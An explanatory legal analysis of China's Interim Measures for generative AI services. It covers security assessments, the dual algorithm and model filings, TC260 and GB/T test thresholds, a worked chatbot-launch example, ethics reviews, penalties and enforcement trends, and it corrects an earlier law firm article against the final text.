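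The 2026 rules on AI companions also protect adults, but only on services that simulate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Providers may not design these services to induce emotional dependence in users of any age, according to the legal forum Just Security. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists added protections for minors and the elderly. Work assistants and question-and-answer tools are exempt if they involve no sustained emotional interaction, so for an ordinary chatbot the duty still concerns minors.

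Gong's other mistakes about users also match the April draft. The article lists requests to correct, delete or mask personal information, as the draft did. It also says that providers must suspend or end service to users who breach commercial ethics or social morality, which the final text no longer mentions. Most likely, the firm reused parts of its earlier comments on the draft in the July article. A company that relied on the article would have been too cautious about accuracy and addiction, but it could have overlooked people's right to see and copy their data.

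## When must a provider be assessed and file, and what happens if it does not comply?

Article 6 of the April draft would have required every provider of a public generative AI service to submit a security assessment to the CAC and file its algorithm before launch. Article 17 of the Interim Measures limits both duties to services that meet the public opinion test.

The CAC made two less obvious changes to the same article. The draft named the 2018 CAC rules that governed the assessment. Article 17 refers only to "relevant state provisions", in AGORA's translation, which left room for a new assessment designed for generative AI. It also omits the draft's requirement that providers complete both steps before offering the service.

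Gong reports the narrower scope correctly but writes that providers must "apply for a government security assessment" before launch. The Library of Congress (2023) also describes an application to the CAC. Both descriptions are closer to the draft than to the final Measures, in which Article 17 requires providers to carry out the assessment. According to LexisNexis, a company also assesses itself under the 2018 rules and is responsible for the result. Gong turned out to be right about the timing, because regulators now expect providers to finish the main filing before launch.

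### The public opinion test

The test predates generative AI. Faegre Drinker's *China Issues Rule on Security Assessment of New Technologies for Online News* (2017) describes a CAC rule, in force from December 2017, that required online news services to assess new technologies that could sway opinion or mobilise people. A year later the CAC extended the requirement well beyond news. USITO's *CAC Releases Regulation on Security Assessment of Internet Information Services* reports that the 2018 rules took effect on 30 November, only 15 days after their release.

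Article 2 of the 2018 rules lists the services that meet the test. The list, as translated by AppInChina (2018), includes forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short videos, webcasts and mini-apps. A second clause adds any other service that lets people express opinions or can mobilise them to do something specific. According to Reuters' *China* (2018), companies had to show that they logged users' real names, network addresses and chat records, and officials could carry out on-site inspections.

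A chatbot doesn't fit this list neatly, because its answer normally reaches one person, while a forum post can reach thousands. The argument for including chatbots is that one model answers millions of people and could influence them all in the same way. The rules set no minimum number of users and no measure of influence, so a cautious company will assume that a general-purpose chatbot meets the test.

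The narrower wording of Article 17 therefore helps fewer companies than it seems to. The provider of a public tool that only generates knitting patterns has a good case for being exempt from assessment and filing, but the provider of a general assistant or an app that writes social media posts does not.

### Two filings instead of one

Article 24 of the 2022 recommendation rules requires the algorithm filing. The company must submit its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. The deadline is ten working days after the service starts, so the rules as written allow a company to file after launch. The filing goes to the central CAC, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

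Providers must make a filing for the model itself as well as for the algorithm (IAPP, *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, 2025), although Article 17 does not mention the model filing. Yin and colleagues call this "dual filing". The provider submits the model filing to the provincial office of the CAC, and the national CAC records its completion.

Gong's July 2023 article could hardly have described the model filing, which the first 11 companies passed on 31 August, according to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. A reader who relied on that article alone would have prepared for the easier of the two filings. In the model filing, the company submits its security assessment with supporting evidence, and regulators can ask for changes to the report. The company needs a result, not just a submitted form, before it can safely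 launch.

The latest official figures are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, and local offices had registered another 955 applications or functions built on filed models. An app already online must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number.

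| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Local registrations more than doubled in ten months, which suggests many companies now build on a model someone else has filed and use the lighter registration process. The totals don't show how many applicants failed, gave up or waited for months.

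### How the standards turn duties into tests

On 29 February 2024, TC260 published TC260-003, which set numerical targets for providers where the Interim Measures require only "effective measures". Bird & Bird cited it in the 2024 note as practical guidance on complying with the Interim Measures, including how to conduct the security assessment, but did not discuss the figures.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), in CSET's translation, lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of individuals. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medical information. A provider tests its training data and its model's answers against this list.

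| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of the listed risks |
| The model's answers | 1,000 test questions | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
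| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

Before collecting data, the provider also samples each source. If more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy", the provider must not use that source.

Under the requirement in the last row of the table, a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything. The questions a model should answer have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects. A chatbot that changes the subject whenever someone mentions Chinese politics could therefore fail, because it has to answer such questions while avoiding the prohibited content.

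The company writes its own test questions. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 to test the model's answers and two banks of at least 500 each to test refusals, and it should update the questions at least monthly. The sample sizes are reasonable, since a model that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of reaching 90% in a random sample of 1,000. But a company that writes easy questions can get a good score from a poor model, so how reliable the score is depends heavily on whether officials look at the questions or run their own.

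A company may assess itself or hire an outside assessor. If it assesses itself, its legal representative and the people in charge of the assessment and its legal review must sign the report. The report marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable. It can conclude that the company only partly meets the requirements if it explains the gaps, but TC260-003 does not specify whether the CAC will accept such a report.

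A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced this document on 1 November 2025. CSET's translation shows the same sample sizes and pass rates. The new standard adds detail on checking records, requires test questions for every language and type of output the service offers, and covers models that run on a user's own device. Companies including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it, so large developers can presumably meet the thresholds.

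The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, not mandatory. Legal 500 notes that regulators still refer widely to recommended standards when judging compliance. By its own terms, this standard also supports filing and registration, so a company that ignored it would have to persuade officials that its own methods were as good.

TC260-003 also required anyone building on another company's foundation model to choose one already filed with the regulator. The new standard's requirements for models omit this rule, but the registration system has much the same effect because its lighter local route is open only to apps that call a filed model. An app built on an unfiled foreign model cannot use that route.

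### Launching a consumer chatbot

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained its own model and wants to offer a text chatbot to anyone in mainland China. The usual order would be roughly this:

1. The company decides whether the public opinion test applies. The chatbot will discuss news and politics with anyone who downloads it, so the company assumes that it does.
2. It samples its data sources, drops one in which 7% of the pages contain prohibited material, and filters the rest. People then check 4,000 items and find problems in 120. That is a pass rate of 97%, one point above the minimum. The company also runs its software checks.
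3. It tests the model. Of 1,000 answers, 73 contain a listed risk, which is acceptable. But the model also refuses 21 of the 300 questions that it should answer, or 7%, which is too many. The company adjusts the model and repeats the tests, since a model that refuses less may also produce more prohibited content.
4. It writes the assessment report and submits the model filing to the CAC's office in Zhejiang province. Officials may ask for changes before the national CAC completes the filing.
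5. It files the algorithm with the central CAC and obtains any other licences it needs. It can prepare these while it waits for the model filing.
6. It launches the app, displays the model's name and filing number, and publishes who the service is for and what it should be used for.
7. It keeps monitoring the answers and assesses the model again after each important update.

If the company had used another firm's filed model through an API, it would have registered the app with the local office instead of making the national model filing.

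### Showing regulators the data and the algorithm

Article 19 of the final text requires providers to cooperate with inspections, explain where their training data came from, how they labelled it and how the algorithm works, and give inspectors technical help. Gong instead says that providers must, on request, give the authorities information that may affect users' trust and choices, such as the source, scale, type and quality of the training data. This repeats Article 17 of the draft almost word for word.

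The final version no longer mentions users' trust or the quality of the data. It also requires anyone involved in an assessment or inspection to keep trade secrets and personal information confidential, a protection for companies that Gong leaves out. This matters to a developer whose main advantage over competitors is its data mix, although the article names no specific penalty for an official who leaks it.

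### Licences, foreign investment and ethics

Article 23 requires providers to obtain any permits needed under other laws. Gong found no licence specifically for generative AI but listed several that might apply, including those for internet content, online publishing and audio-visual programmes. The list is useful because the permits a provider needs depend on its product. A chatbot that only answers questions may need fewer than a service that also publishes novels or streams video.

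Gong also knew of no foreign investment rule aimed at generative AI. That was accurate but could mislead a foreign investor, because China's list of restricted industries bars foreign investment in online publishing and audio-visual programme services, both of which are on Gong's checklist. Article 23 of the Interim Measures states only that foreign investment must comply with the relevant laws, so IAPP overstates it in saying that the Measures "expressly" permit foreign companies to set up businesses offering generative AI in China.

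Foreign brands can complete the filing. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a November report that Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, had completed its filing for tablets and laptops.

Gong expected stricter ethics reviews, citing a 2022 government opinion and a draft regulation on reviewing scientific research. That forecast was right, as the general ethics review rules took effect in December 2023, according to IAPP, and separate rules for AI followed in March 2026. Companies and universities that develop AI must now set up an ethics committee, and Legal 500 lists three kinds of high-risk work that also need review by outside experts.

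One of the three categories is the development of models that can mobilise public opinion or influence social values. This closely resembles the public opinion test, so the Hangzhou company might need an expert ethics review as well as its two filings. If officials interpreted the category as broadly as the test, most general chatbots would need an expert review. Legal 500 elsewhere describes the category as models with a "significant impact" on public opinion, which would cover fewer chatbots.

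### Is a provider's exposure no greater than before?

The April draft allowed a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if no existing law set a penalty and either the provider refused to correct the problem or the case was serious. The CAC deleted the fine. Regulators instead apply the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the PIPL and other laws, under Article 21 of the final text. Gong concludes that the penalties "do not go beyond" those in existing laws and regulations.

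Where existing laws do not cover a violation, Article 21 lets regulators issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. A company that never wrote proper rules for its data labellers may have broken no older law but could still have its service suspended. For a large chatbot company, a week offline would cost far more than 100,000 yuan (about 14,000 US dollars).

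Article 31 of the recommendation rules also sets a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, the same range as the deleted fine, for serious failures to make the algorithm filing.

Existing laws can impose much larger penalties than the draft proposed. The PIPL allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious violations, so a chatbot company that trained on personal data without a legal basis already risked such a fine. Gong's point holds in this case because the Interim Measures did not create that risk.

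Since Gong wrote, amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, have raised the maximum fine for failing to stop or remove prohibited content from 500,000 yuan to 10 million yuan. The highest fines are reserved for especially serious consequences. Because Article 21 of the Interim Measures refers to the Cybersecurity Law, providers can now be fined more without any change to the Measures.

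Gong's conclusion is therefore a fair description of the maximum fines in July 2023, but a poor guide to a company's overall risk, because the Interim Measures gave regulators more duties to enforce and the power to suspend services for breaches that no other law covered.

### How strictly do regulators enforce the rules?

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the Interim Measures are lenient, offering the Chinese public little protection and mainly signaling to industry that the government wants AI to grow. The state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to hold them back. Zhang also thinks that American restrictions on chip exports and a weak economy made strict regulation less likely, and warns that leniency could allow serious accidents.

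Others see the rules as a burden. Zhang cites industry experts who feared that duties on content, data and copyright would slow Chinese innovation. Zhang also cites two Chinese lawyers, Lizhi Yuan and Lei Zhu, who found the new security assessment much more demanding than earlier ones for online services. Zhang's own description of the assessment fits poorly with the argument for leniency, since Zhang calls China the only country to require what amounts to a licence before launch.

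The two sides are partly describing different stages. Entry requirements are strict, and a company has to test thousands of items and satisfy officials before it can offer a general chatbot. Once it is in the market, political content remains a serious risk, but regulators have been more relaxed about ordinary errors. The growing number of filings supports Zhang to some extent, because a government that wanted to hold the industry back would be unlikely to have let 1,245 services through.

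But Zhang was writing in early 2024, and enforcement has increased since. IAPP describes several campaigns by the CAC and other agencies against companies that skipped the model or algorithm filing, spread misinformation or mishandled personal data. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* said enforcement on AI and online platforms was "significantly intensified" in late 2025. According to Legal 500, the CAC began a nationwide campaign in April 2026 that again targeted missing filings, along with weak content review and poor control of training data, and opened a platform for public complaints in June.

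Neither IAPP nor Legal 500 names a company that regulators fined under the Interim Measures. The campaigns show that regulators look for unfiled services, but they are weaker evidence that regulators will catch a filed service that later falls below the 90% standard. A company that skips the filing runs the clearest risk, because anyone can check whether its app displays a filing number.
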